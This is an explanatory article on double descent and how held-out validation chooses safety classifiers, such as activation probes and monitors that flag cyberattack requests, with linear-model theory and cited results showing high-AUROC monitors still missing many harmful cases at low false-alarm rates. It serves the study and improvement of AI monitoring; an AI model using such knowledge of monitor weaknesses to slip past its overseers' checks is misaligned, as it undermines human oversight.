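# Choosing safety classifiers by held-out validation when models can fit their training data perfectly

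## What are double descent, the interpolation threshold and validation-based selection?

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine learning model's error on new examples changes as the model gains capacity, meaning flexibility to fit data. The error first falls, then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the point where the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Held-out validation is the standard way to choose among trained models. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training, score every model on them and take the one that scores best. Both apply to safety classifiers, which are models that label a prompt, reply or action as harmful or acceptable. Developers often train these on a few thousand examples, each described by several thousand numbers, and at those sizes a classifier can fit its training data exactly.

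### A team choosing a probe

Suppose a team wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks before a language model answers them. As the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The team trains probes, which are small classifiers that take these activations as input and output a harmfulness score. Experts have labelled 6,000 prompts. The team uses 4,000 of them, the training set, to fit each probe's weights, and another 1,000, the validation set, to compare the finished probes. It uses the last 1,000, the test set, only after choosing a probe, to estimate how well that probe does on prompts that played no part in training or choosing it.

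The team trains five candidate linear probes, which take 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 activation values as input. Each probe has one weight per value, and the number of inputs is a rough measure of its capacity. The team ships the probe with the best validation score.

Suppose the team fits the weights by least squares, which minimises the squared gap between score and label. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, a slope and a height, so it can pass exactly through any two points with different horizontal positions. Similarly, a probe with 4,000 weights can in general reproduce all 4,000 training labels exactly, including any that the experts got wrong. This exact fit is called interpolation, and the interpolation threshold is the capacity at which a training procedure first achieves it, here 4,000 inputs.

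Real projects select classifiers in much the same way, but from a wider range of candidates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and reported its loss on the test set. The loss is a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This selection lowered test loss by 0.008 on average compared with taking the median starting point. The best starting point on the test set was often much better than the one picked by validation, though the team had deliberately drawn its validation and test prompts from different kinds of input.

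In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six probe designs for spotting conversations that could lead to significant harm. They chose the design with the best average score on their development data, which they used as a validation set, but another design did slightly better on the test data. Their simplest probes have 8,192 weights, one for each activation value at the layer they read, and their training set has about 8,000 examples. A least-squares fit at those sizes would be almost exactly at the interpolation threshold. However, they trained by gradient steps and stopped early, so the similar sizes aren't evidence that their probes had a peak in test error.

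### What else developers choose this way

Many safety classifiers take text directly as input. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, is a language model trained on texts labeled for whether they fall under any of a list of hazards. A monitor is a safety classifier that runs while an AI system is in use and raises an alarm when its score exceeds a set threshold. An activation monitor is a probe used as a monitor, trained on activations paired with labels for the prompts that produced them.

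A refusal detector learns from replies or activations labelled by whether the model refused or answered, and it predicts whether a model has refused a request or is about to. Those labels often come from searching for stock phrases. For example, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which misses refusals worded differently.

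A reward model scores replies for quality, and developers use its scores to train or rank other models. They usually train it on pairs of replies, each labeled to show which one a person or another AI preferred. Validation typically counts the held-out pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher.

### Two ways to score a monitor

The usual validation score for classifiers and monitors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A monitor in use also needs a threshold for raising alarms, and its operators can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of harmful examples the monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag a given share of harmless ones.

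Two monitors can have the same AUROC but differ widely in detection. In the table, probes A and B each rank the same ten prompts, five harmful (H) and five harmless (o). Each probe ranks the harmful prompt higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt.

| Probe | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught with no false alarms | Caught with one false alarm in five |
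|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H o H H H H o o o o | 0.84 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | H H H H o o o o H o | 0.84 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Probe B is better if every alarm blocks a user, and probe A is better if an alarm only sends the prompt to a second, more careful check. The team cannot tell from the AUROC which of the two probes it has.

In practice, a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch when false alarms must be rare. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose belongs to a group with a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the test data, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, one monitor reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of harmful cases at a threshold meant to hold false alarms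 to 5%. The study's preset minimum for a useful monitor was 80%.

### From one descent to two

In the classical account, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as its capacity grows. A probe with too few inputs underfits: it misses real patterns and does badly on both training and new prompts. Adding inputs lets it fit more of the real patterns, so its error on new prompts falls. Past some point it also fits accidents of the 4,000 training prompts, which is overfitting, and the error rises again. Statisticians attribute the left side of the U to bias, which is error from a model too rigid for the problem, and the right side to variance, which is error from sensitivity to the particular training sample. The practical advice was to look for the bottom of the U and to treat a perfect fit to the training data as a warning.

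Many large neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, which conflicts with that advice. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed a single curve that covers both the U and these networks. In one experiment they trained classifiers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using what amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values. The number of random features in that layer set the capacity. With few features, the test error followed the U. At 10,000 features, one per training image, the classifier fitted every training image and had no predictive ability on new ones. Beyond that point accuracy improved sharply and eventually exceeded its level at the bottom of the U. They suggest that larger models have many exact fits available and that the training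 procedure tends to settle on a smooth one.

For a model with a single output, such as a harmful-or-harmless probe, the interpolation threshold is about one parameter per example. Models with more outputs need more parameters to reach it. When Belkin and colleagues trained all the weights of a small network to sort 4,000 digits into ten classes, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of classes. By the same calculation, a dataset with a million images in a thousand classes would need around a billion parameters.

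*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the second descent does not guarantee that a larger model beats a smaller one, and that error still splits into bias and variance, with the variance rising and then falling. The lowest point of the curve may lie on either side of the peak.

### Size, data and training time

Belkin and colleagues drew their curve against model size. But the peak belongs to the passage from not being able to fit the training data to just being able to, and there are other ways to make that passage. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, put this into a definition. They take a training procedure T, which covers the model's design, the optimiser and the length of training, and define its effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

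EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n random examples is at most ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance. They used 0.1 but say they have no principled way to choose it. They hypothesize that added complexity lowers test error when EMC(T) is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise or lower it when the two are close. The width of this critical zone depends on the data and the training procedure, in ways they do not fully understand.

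The definition gives double descent three possible horizontal axes. For the team with the probes, they correspond to three ordinary decisions.

**Model size or input dimension.** In the standard picture of double descent, the team keeps its 4,000 training prompts fixed and increases the number of inputs from 500 to 8,000, crossing the interpolation threshold at 4,000 inputs.

**Number of training examples.** The team keeps the probe with 4,000 inputs and pays for more labels. With 1,000 prompts, the probe has more weights than prompts and fits them all. At 4,000 prompts it can barely fit them all, and at 16,000 it no longer can. Test error may therefore rise as the team goes from 1,000 prompts to 4,000, then fall as it adds more. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case, with the input dimension fixed and the sample growing. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same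 effect in a translation model, which did worse after training on 4.5 times as many sentences.

**Training time.** A network can fit more examples the longer it trains, so a large enough one can start below its threshold and cross it during training. Its test error may then fall, rise and fall again while its size and data stay the same. Developers are choosing a training time whenever they save copies of a model during training and use validation to pick one. McKenzie and colleagues did this with the language models they trained to compare with their probes. The best copies came within the first five passes through the data, although training ran for as many as 25.

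Stopping training early can keep a model from reaching the peak. OpenAI, in its summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, says that the pattern appears in networks trained without early stopping or regularisation (penalties and other methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). The peak stands out most when some training labels are wrong, and is small and easy to miss otherwise.

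### Early history

Belkin and colleagues named double descent and suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked it, partly because regularisation hides the peak. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues replied that researchers had known of it for thirty years. The first published example came in 1989, when Vallet and colleagues plotted the error of linear classifiers on artificial data against the number of examples and found a peak. Opper and colleagues published the first theory in 1990. They proved that, for very large models of a particular kind, error falls as the ratio of examples to inputs, which physicists working on learning often used as their horizontal axis, moves away from one in either direction. In 2000 Robert Duin plotted error on real data against the number of inputs, and his curves look much like the ones that later became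 famous.

Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin's group went well beyond this, with results for two-layer networks and random forests. They also note that some of the old experiments show no peak. In the same tests, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest gap, improved steadily. A peak therefore depends on the training method as well as on the numbers of weights and examples.

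Researchers still disagree about how much double descent matters. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with simple linear models and argues that it is not unique to neural networks and is no reason to rewrite the theory of learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear when developers measure how language models improve with size. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that exact results exist for linear regression and a few related models, but that there is no complete theory for other models.

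### A bad model and a wrong score

Validation can still be reliable near the interpolation threshold, even though models behave strangely there. Suppose the team's probe with 4,000 inputs mislabels 40% of new prompts, while the probes with 1,000 and 8,000 inputs mislabel 8% and 6%. If the 4,000-input probe also mislabels about 40% of the validation set, its validation score is accurate and the team rejects it. The team has then wasted one training run because of the peak, but has not chosen a bad classifier.

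A wrong score is a different failure, in which a probe does well on the validation set but badly in use. This can happen when the validation prompts are near-copies of training prompts, or when real attackers write in a style that no validation prompt contains. A probe of any size can fail this way, including one with 500 inputs that is far from its interpolation threshold.

Once probes interpolate, their training error can't be used to choose between them. Every least-squares probe with 4,000 or more inputs fits its training set perfectly, so the training error is zero both for the probe that mislabels 40% of new prompts and for the one that mislabels 6%. Belkin and colleagues observe the same in their own models past the threshold. The team can tell the two probes apart only by their held-out scores, so the accuracy of those scores matters much more.

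## Why does test error peak at the threshold and then fall?

A least-squares probe at the interpolation threshold does badly because it turns small errors in its training labels into large errors in its weights. With many more inputs than that, the same label errors do less damage. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) worked this out exactly for linear models in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. They assume n training examples, each a list x of p inputs, with labels

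y = x · β + noise

Here β is the list of true weights, and its squared length, r², measures the strength of the signal. The variance of the noise is s², where noise includes labelling mistakes and anything else about the label that the inputs can't predict.

Least squares has one best fit when p is smaller than n, but when p is larger, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training labels exactly. Minimum-norm least squares uses the set with the smallest squared length. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to the same solution when it starts from zero weights, so a team can end up with the minimum-norm fit without choosing it.

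### Two prompts and two inputs

Suppose a probe has two inputs and two training prompts, with activation values (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The true score is the first value, so both labels should be 1, but an expert has labelled the second prompt 1.1. The only weights that fit both labels are 0 and 1, whereas the true weights are 1 and 0. For a new prompt with values (1, −1), the probe predicts −1 instead of 1, so a labelling error of 0.1 has caused a prediction error of 2.

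The two prompts differ only in their second value, by 0.1, and their labels also differ by 0.1. To fit both labels exactly, the model has to produce the whole difference in labels from that small difference in inputs, which requires a weight of 1 on the second value.

Adding a third input that is 0 for the first prompt and 1 for the second makes many exact fits possible. The shortest one accounts for nearly all of the labelling error with a weight of about 0.1 on the new input. The error therefore shifts each of the original weights by only about 0.005, compared with 1 when there were two inputs.

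### Near-zero singular values

The general case works the same way. Put the training inputs in a table X with n rows and p columns. Linear algebra splits the space of inputs into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value d, which measures how widely the training examples spread along it. To find the weight along a direction, least squares divides a combination of the labels by d, and so it divides the noise by d as well. Noise with variance s² becomes an error with variance s²/d² in the weights. Suppose the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount, here with variance 1. The expected squared error that noise causes on new examples is then

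noise error = s² × (1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + …)

with one term for each nonzero singular value. In the small example the singular values are about 2.05 and 0.05, and the second one multiplies noise by 20. The third input raises it to 0.65.

*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding a column to X cannot raise its smallest singular value before the threshold, p = n, and cannot lower any of its n singular values from the threshold on. The noise error therefore never falls as inputs are added up to the threshold, and never rises after that. The theorem holds for any new input, even one unrelated to the label.

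According to random matrix theory, when the inputs are isotropic, the smallest singular value is close to the difference between √n and √p, where n is the number of training prompts and p is the number of inputs to the probe. With 4,000 training prompts, that is about 18 for a probe with 2,000 inputs and about 26 for one with 8,000. With 4,000 inputs, the two square roots are equal and the smallest singular value is typically around 0.02 or less, so the fit multiplies the noise variance along that one direction by thousands.

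A few directions also dominate in small neural networks. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, whose inverse grows very large near the threshold. On each of three image datasets, the lowest 0.5% of the Hessian's eigenvalues accounted for at least 60% of the inverse's trace.

### The size of the peak

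Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together with the ratio g = p/n fixed. For isotropic inputs, the excess error, which is the expected squared gap between the prediction and x · β, approaches

s² g/(1 − g) for g below 1

r² (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1

The terms in s² are the error from noise. For Gaussian inputs, the sum of 1/d² averages p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. For large n, these become g/(1 − g) and 1/(g − 1). The term in r² is the signal the probe misses. A training set of 4,000 prompts carries information about the weights only in the 4,000 directions it spans. With 8,000 inputs, the minimum-norm fit gives zero weight to the other 4,000 directions, so it loses half of the signal on average.

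The table shows this calculation for r² = 5 and s² = 1. A probe that gives every prompt a score of zero would have an excess error of 5.

| g | Inputs, with 4,000 prompts | Missed signal | Noise error | Excess error | Squared length of fitted weights (true value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 3,600 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 4,400 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
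| 2 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The probes on either side of the threshold are worse than no probe. Beyond the threshold, the noise error shrinks quickly because the fit can reproduce each label error with small weights on many inputs, so the weights get shorter (last column). The missed signal grows at the same time, so test error soon stops falling. In this example, its lowest value past the threshold is about 3.5, near g = 1.8, and it then climbs back towards 5.

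Test error falls a second time here, but the larger models do not beat small ones. The error is 1 at g = 0.5 and falls to zero as g approaches zero. Hastie and colleagues find that when the signal is no stronger than the noise, every fit past the threshold is worse than predicting zero.

### When the larger model wins

The comparison above puts large models at a disadvantage because the p inputs contain all of the signal, whatever p is, so a larger p only spreads the same signal over more inputs. Real teams usually add inputs because the ones they have miss some of the signal.

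Hastie and colleagues model this by letting the label depend on inputs that the probe doesn't receive. If the probe's inputs carry a share k of the signal, the probe can't capture the remaining r²(1 − k). That missing part also acts as noise in the labels, so the noise variance in the formulas rises from s² to s² + r²(1 − k), while the signal falls to r²k. Test error can therefore peak even when every label is correct, if the inputs can't fully predict the labels.

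Whether test error then falls lower above the threshold than below it depends on how quickly new inputs add signal. In one of their examples, the missing share is (1 + g) to the power −a. With r² = 5 and s² = 1 as before, a = 2 gives a lowest error of 4.6 below the threshold, near g = 0.2, and 4.1 above it, near g = 2.8, so the larger model is modestly better. With a = 5, the first few inputs carry nearly all of the signal, and the lowest error is 2.2 below the threshold, near g = 0.4, and 3.5 above it.

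The larger model has a clearer advantage when each input is a noisy reading of the same few hidden variables. For probes, this would mean that thousands of activation values reflect a handful of properties of the prompt. Each added input then helps average out the noise in the others. Hastie and colleagues found that the test error of such a model keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest when the number of inputs is very large.

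### Separating instead of fitting

To classify prompts as harmful or harmless, a probe only needs a boundary that separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. This can be done with fewer inputs than an exact least-squares fit, which must reproduce the label values.

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling n points in d dimensions a flat boundary through the origin can separate. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's argument, which adds one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, and one old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. The labellings that yield two are those that a boundary could separate in one dimension fewer. Writing C(n, d) for the number of separable labellings,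 this gives

C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

For n points in d dimensions, the share of all labellings that a boundary can separate equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the probability is exactly one half. For example, with four points in two dimensions, a line through the origin can separate 8 of the 16 labellings.

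A probe that reads 3,584 activation values and has no offset, so that its boundary passes through the origin, can separate any labelling of up to 3,584 prompts. (An offset counts as one more dimension.) At 7,168 prompts it can separate half of all labellings. That share drops abruptly around this point, from about 98% at 7,000 prompts to about 2% at 7,340. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that the curve approaches a step as the dimension grows. The same probe fitted by least squares reaches its threshold at 3,584 prompts instead of 7,168.

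Cover's count requires the points to be in general position, roughly meaning that they have no special alignment. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that fewer labellings are separable when this condition fails. If the activations of all the training prompts lay in a subspace of 1,000 dimensions, random labels would stop being separable at around 2,000 prompts, not 7,168. Counting weights can therefore put the threshold in the wrong place. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, propose counting only the directions in parameter space that the data determine, and argue that this effective dimensionality makes double descent easier to understand.

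### Why signal moves the threshold

Cover's count assumes random labels, with every labelling equally likely. Real labels are related to the activations, and most harmful prompts already lie on the same side of the boundary. The probe needs its spare flexibility only to fit the exceptions, so it can separate more prompts than Cover's count suggests.

In *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) found the exact threshold for Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model, in which the probability of a label rises smoothly with a weighted sum of the inputs. The threshold is sharp and depends on both p/n and the strength of the signal. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extended the result to many other models with two possible labels, and to elliptical inputs, a family that includes the Gaussian.

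Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019) give a formula in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* that also covers two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each label. If the clouds overlap so much that even the best possible boundary mislabels 16% of prompts, the formula implies that the probe with 3,584 inputs can separate training sets of up to about 13,300 prompts. If the best boundary mislabels only 2.3%, the limit rises to about 74,000. In both cases, the probe can interpolate larger training sets than it could if the labels were random.

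Few teams have 74,000 labelled prompts, so a linear probe on a fairly easy task will often separate its training set perfectly.

### What happens to a classifier past its threshold

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, minimises the log loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct labels. When the classes overlap, some finite set of weights minimises this loss. If a linear boundary separates them, no finite set does, because doubling any weights that separate the classes makes the model more confident in its correct answers and lowers the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

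Deng and colleagues used this to compute the test error on both sides of the threshold. Their model has d inputs and the classifier uses only the first p, so each added input brings some new signal. They found double descent, with one low point on each side of the threshold, and simulations with a few hundred inputs matched the theory closely. When every input carried an equal part of the signal, the lowest error came past the threshold at all the signal strengths they plotted. When the signal was concentrated in the early inputs, the low point below the threshold could be the lower of the two. More training data did not always help. One classifier that used about 40% of the inputs had its lowest error with the smallest of three training sets and its highest with the largest, which was three times as large as the smallest.

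*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) covers a setting closer to the first table, with isotropic inputs that contain all of the signal. It finds no second descent there, and the error of the maximum-margin classifier rises steadily with p/n towards 50% past the threshold. Classification error doesn't have to fall just beyond the threshold as squared error does, because it can't exceed 100%, whereas squared error is infinite at the threshold. When the added inputs bring new signal, the classifier's error falls past the threshold until no informative inputs are left to add, and then it rises. In a model that approximates a two-layer network with a random first layer, the error keeps falling as the network gets wider.

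Training error is zero for every classifier past the threshold, so they also tested whether margin width could stand in for test error. Under a classical bound, a wider margin implies a lower error. In their isotropic setting, the margin and the error rise together as inputs are added, and the bound is never below 100%. Deng and colleagues likewise found that a normalised margin moved in one direction while the test error fell and then rose. A team that chose its probe by training margin could therefore pick one with among the highest test errors.

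### Loss and classification error can disagree

The choice of held-out score also matters. If we use only the sign of the outputs from the table's five least-squares probes, the share of new Gaussian examples that get the wrong sign equals the angle between the fitted and true weights, divided by 180 degrees. As g rises from 0.5 to 10, the shares are 13%, 30%, 32%, 30% and 41%.

The probe at g = 10 has less than half the squared error of the one at g = 1.1, but it gets more signs wrong. Its weight vector is so short that all its scores are close to zero, which keeps the squared error below 5 however badly it ranks the prompts. The weight vector at g = 1.1 is far too long, so the probe makes large errors, which squaring magnifies. But that vector points closer to the true direction, and the sign of a score depends only on the vector's direction.

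Validation log loss can also get steadily worse during training while the probe's decisions hardly change. When the probe can separate the training set, longer training makes its weights larger but changes their direction less and less. The number of held-out prompts it mislabels levels off, while the log loss on each of those prompts keeps growing.

### How a ridge penalty flattens the peak

A ridge penalty adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. In a direction with singular value d, plain least squares multiplies the labels by 1/d. With the penalty, the multiplier becomes

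d/(d² + λ)

When d is large, this is nearly 1/d. As d approaches zero, the multiplier goes to zero instead of infinity, and it never exceeds 1/(2√λ). In the example with two prompts and two inputs, a penalty of λ = 0.1 cuts the weak direction's multiplier from 20 to about 0.5 and changes the strong direction's multiplier by about 2%.

The best λ for isotropic inputs is p s²/r², so the penalty should be heavier when labels are noisier. With r² = 5, s² = 1 and 4,000 inputs, the best λ is 800. Under Hastie and colleagues' formula for the error at this penalty, the excess errors at the five ratios in the table change from 1, 9, 10.5, 3.5 and 4.6 without a penalty to 0.7, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.6 with it. The penalty removes the peak but makes almost no difference at g = 10, where noise was no longer the main source of error.

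Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that this is no accident of the numbers. With the best λ, the expected test error never rises as the training set grows. Their proof uses the singular values again. At the best λ, the excess error is the average, over random training sets, of

s²/(d₁² + λ) + s²/(d₂² + λ) + …

with one term for each of the p inputs, counting d as zero in directions that the data do not reach. A new training example can't lower any singular value, so no term can grow. Without the penalty, a new example can turn a direction the fit had ignored into one with a tiny d, and that adds a huge error. The guarantee also holds if λ is larger than the best value.

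The theorem requires Gaussian, isotropic inputs, a linear true relation, and noise with the same variance everywhere. A second theorem, on model size, assumes that the model receives a random projection of such inputs onto fewer dimensions. It shows that a larger projection is never worse when λ is tuned for each size. Both results concern the error averaged over training sets, so two candidates can still be ranked in the wrong order on any one set.

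The guarantee can fail outside these conditions. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case with two inputs. In this case, 98% of examples involve only the first input and have exact labels. The other 2% involve only the second and are randomly labeled plus or minus 20. With the best λ, the expected error rises from under 8.16 to over 8.17 when the training set grows from one example to two. This happens because ridge applies the same λ to both inputs, although the second needs a heavy penalty and the first needs hardly any. Safety data could have this problem if labels are reliable for most kinds of prompt and close to random for a few.

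Activation values are usually correlated, which also breaks the conditions. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that tuned ridge still never gets worse with more data. Their numerical checks support this, but they have no proof. In one simulation with 30 inputs, 15 of which varied much more than the rest, the test error of plain least squares peaked at about 15 and 30 examples, while tuned ridge had no peaks. They saw the same smoothing in classifiers built on random features of clothing images and, for the most part, in small convolutional networks. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

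Teams don't know r² and s², so they have to choose λ by validation. Hastie and colleagues studied leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all examples but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every example. They show that in the limit of large isotropic problems, the λ with the lowest average error does as well as the best possible λ, provided λ is searched over a fixed range above zero.

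The penalty can also change which size of probe is best. In the earlier case where a = 2, the best unpenalised probe had g near 2.8 and an error of 4.1. With λ tuned at every size, the lowest error is about 3.2, at g close to 1, where the unpenalised error is infinite. A team that picked a size using unpenalised probes before tuning λ would miss the best probe, so validation has to compare sizes and penalties together.

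## Do trained neural networks and safety classifiers show double descent?

Neural networks can show double descent, and the clearest examples are networks trained for thousands of passes over data with some wrong labels. Developers usually train safety classifiers more cautiously, which may keep the classifiers from reaching the peak in test error.

### Networks trained for thousands of passes

Most of the evidence comes from *Deep Double Descent*, in which Nakkiran and colleagues varied the size of three kinds of network. Two were image classifiers: a plain five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts between layers. They scaled the width of every layer by a common factor, from very narrow networks to ones wider than the standard ResNet18. The third was a six-layer transformer for translation, in which they varied the length of the vector that represents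 each piece of text.

The researchers trained the image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They trained for 4,000 passes over the images with the Adam optimiser, and for 500,000 steps with plain stochastic gradient descent. They trained the transformers for 80,000 steps. In some runs they added label noise by giving a set share of the images a random wrong label, which stayed the same throughout training.

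| Network | Data | Added label noise | Test error near the interpolation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | None | Plateau |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | Peak |
| Five-layer network | CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Transformer | German–English translation | None | Peak |

So a peak could appear even without deliberate errors in the labels. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the network and the true pattern can have the same effect as noise, as it does in linear models.

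The peak moved towards larger networks whenever the training data became harder to fit, as it did with label noise, more training images and data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each image. Averaging several networks helped most near the threshold, as one would expect if each network there depends heavily on random details of its training.

The effect of training time depended on model size. With 20% label noise, small ResNets never came close to fitting the data and kept improving throughout training. Medium-sized ones barely reached zero training error by the end, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. For large ones, test error fell, rose and fell again. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final test error was lower than its first minimum.

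For the five-layer network on CIFAR-10, using four times as many training images did not reduce the test error over a range of network sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues believe that mechanisms like those in linear models may operate in deep networks, but they leave the full explanation open.

### Does early stopping remove the peak?

Soon after the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarised it in a forum post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (Hubinger, 2019). Hubinger pointed out that a network has to train for quite a while before its error rises and falls a second time, but still took the result as strong evidence that training has a built-in bias towards some of the many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that this bias matters for safety.

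In the discussion, one reader objected that double descent appears only when training runs far longer than necessary. The reader argued that developers in realistic settings stop when the validation score stops improving, and that larger models and more data then always help. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the rise in error, but held that double descent still helps explain why large models do well, because it suggests that larger models tend to find simpler solutions. Another reader accepted that the effect is real in some situations but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones.

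The experiments partly support the objection. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of model sizes around the threshold, which is also where the peak occurs. However, the runs with 10% label noise show that stopping at the first low point can miss a better model later in training.

Many linear probes also get no protection from early stopping, because they are small enough for a solver to find the best weights directly or to run until the weights stop changing. Any protection for these probes has to come from a penalty or from the activations.

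### Penalties and low-dimensional activations

A well-tuned ridge penalty provably removes the peak in the idealised linear setting of the previous section. How strongly a given penalty λ restricts a probe depends on how its activations vary. In a direction with singular value d, the penalised weight is d²/(d² + λ) times the unpenalised one. Adding up these shares gives the effective dimensionality:

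effective dimensionality = d₁²/(d₁² + λ) + d₂²/(d₂² + λ) + …

Wilson uses this quantity as an intuitive count of the parameters that the data determine. Suppose a probe has 3,584 inputs, and the activations vary strongly in 100 directions, where d² is 100λ, and weakly in the other 3,484, where d² is λ/100. The strong directions add about 99 to the sum and the weak ones about 35, so the probe behaves as if it had about 134 weights. With 4,000 training prompts, it is far from its threshold, even though it has nearly as many weights as prompts.

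This protection disappears without the penalty. As λ approaches zero, every term approaches 1, so the effective dimensionality returns to 3,584. The weak directions then have the small singular values that cause the peak.

Pretrained models may well produce activations of this kind, though the evidence comes from image models. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated images from 32 known factors and examined how pretrained image models represented those factors. In one model, DINOv3-B/16, the signal that stayed the same across two drawing styles was concentrated in the top 32 to 64 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

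According to their paper, a linear probe can read a factor accurately even if that factor accounts for little of the variation in the activations. If harmfulness were such a factor, a penalty heavy enough to suppress the weak directions could suppress the harmfulness signal too.

### Few passes over the data

A network can fit more examples the longer it trains, so one that sees each example only a few times may never reach its interpolation threshold. Memorising a wrong label usually takes repeated updates on that example, so such a network has little chance to do it.

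The image classifiers trained with Adam made 4,000 passes through their training data, but the language models that McKenzie and colleagues trained as monitors performed best within their first five. Wilson notes that many large language models are not overparameterised, despite their size, because they are trained on so much text.

Limiting training to a few passes is less likely to stop a fine-tuned safety classifier from fitting its training data perfectly. The classifier may have billions of parameters and only a few thousand labelled examples, so it might fit them all after a handful of passes. Whether the number of passes is small enough depends on how quickly the training error falls.

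### When the horizontal axis changes meaning

All these reasons make the number of parameters a poor guide to the threshold. Wilson illustrates the point with polynomials. A 15th-order polynomial has 16 coefficients and can overfit a small dataset badly. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the power of each term:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of the jth power. The polynomial can still use high powers, but only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In Wilson's tests, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size.

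Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that in models other than deep networks, the second descent appears because researchers switch from one way of adding parameters to another partway along the parameter-count axis. They reran the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

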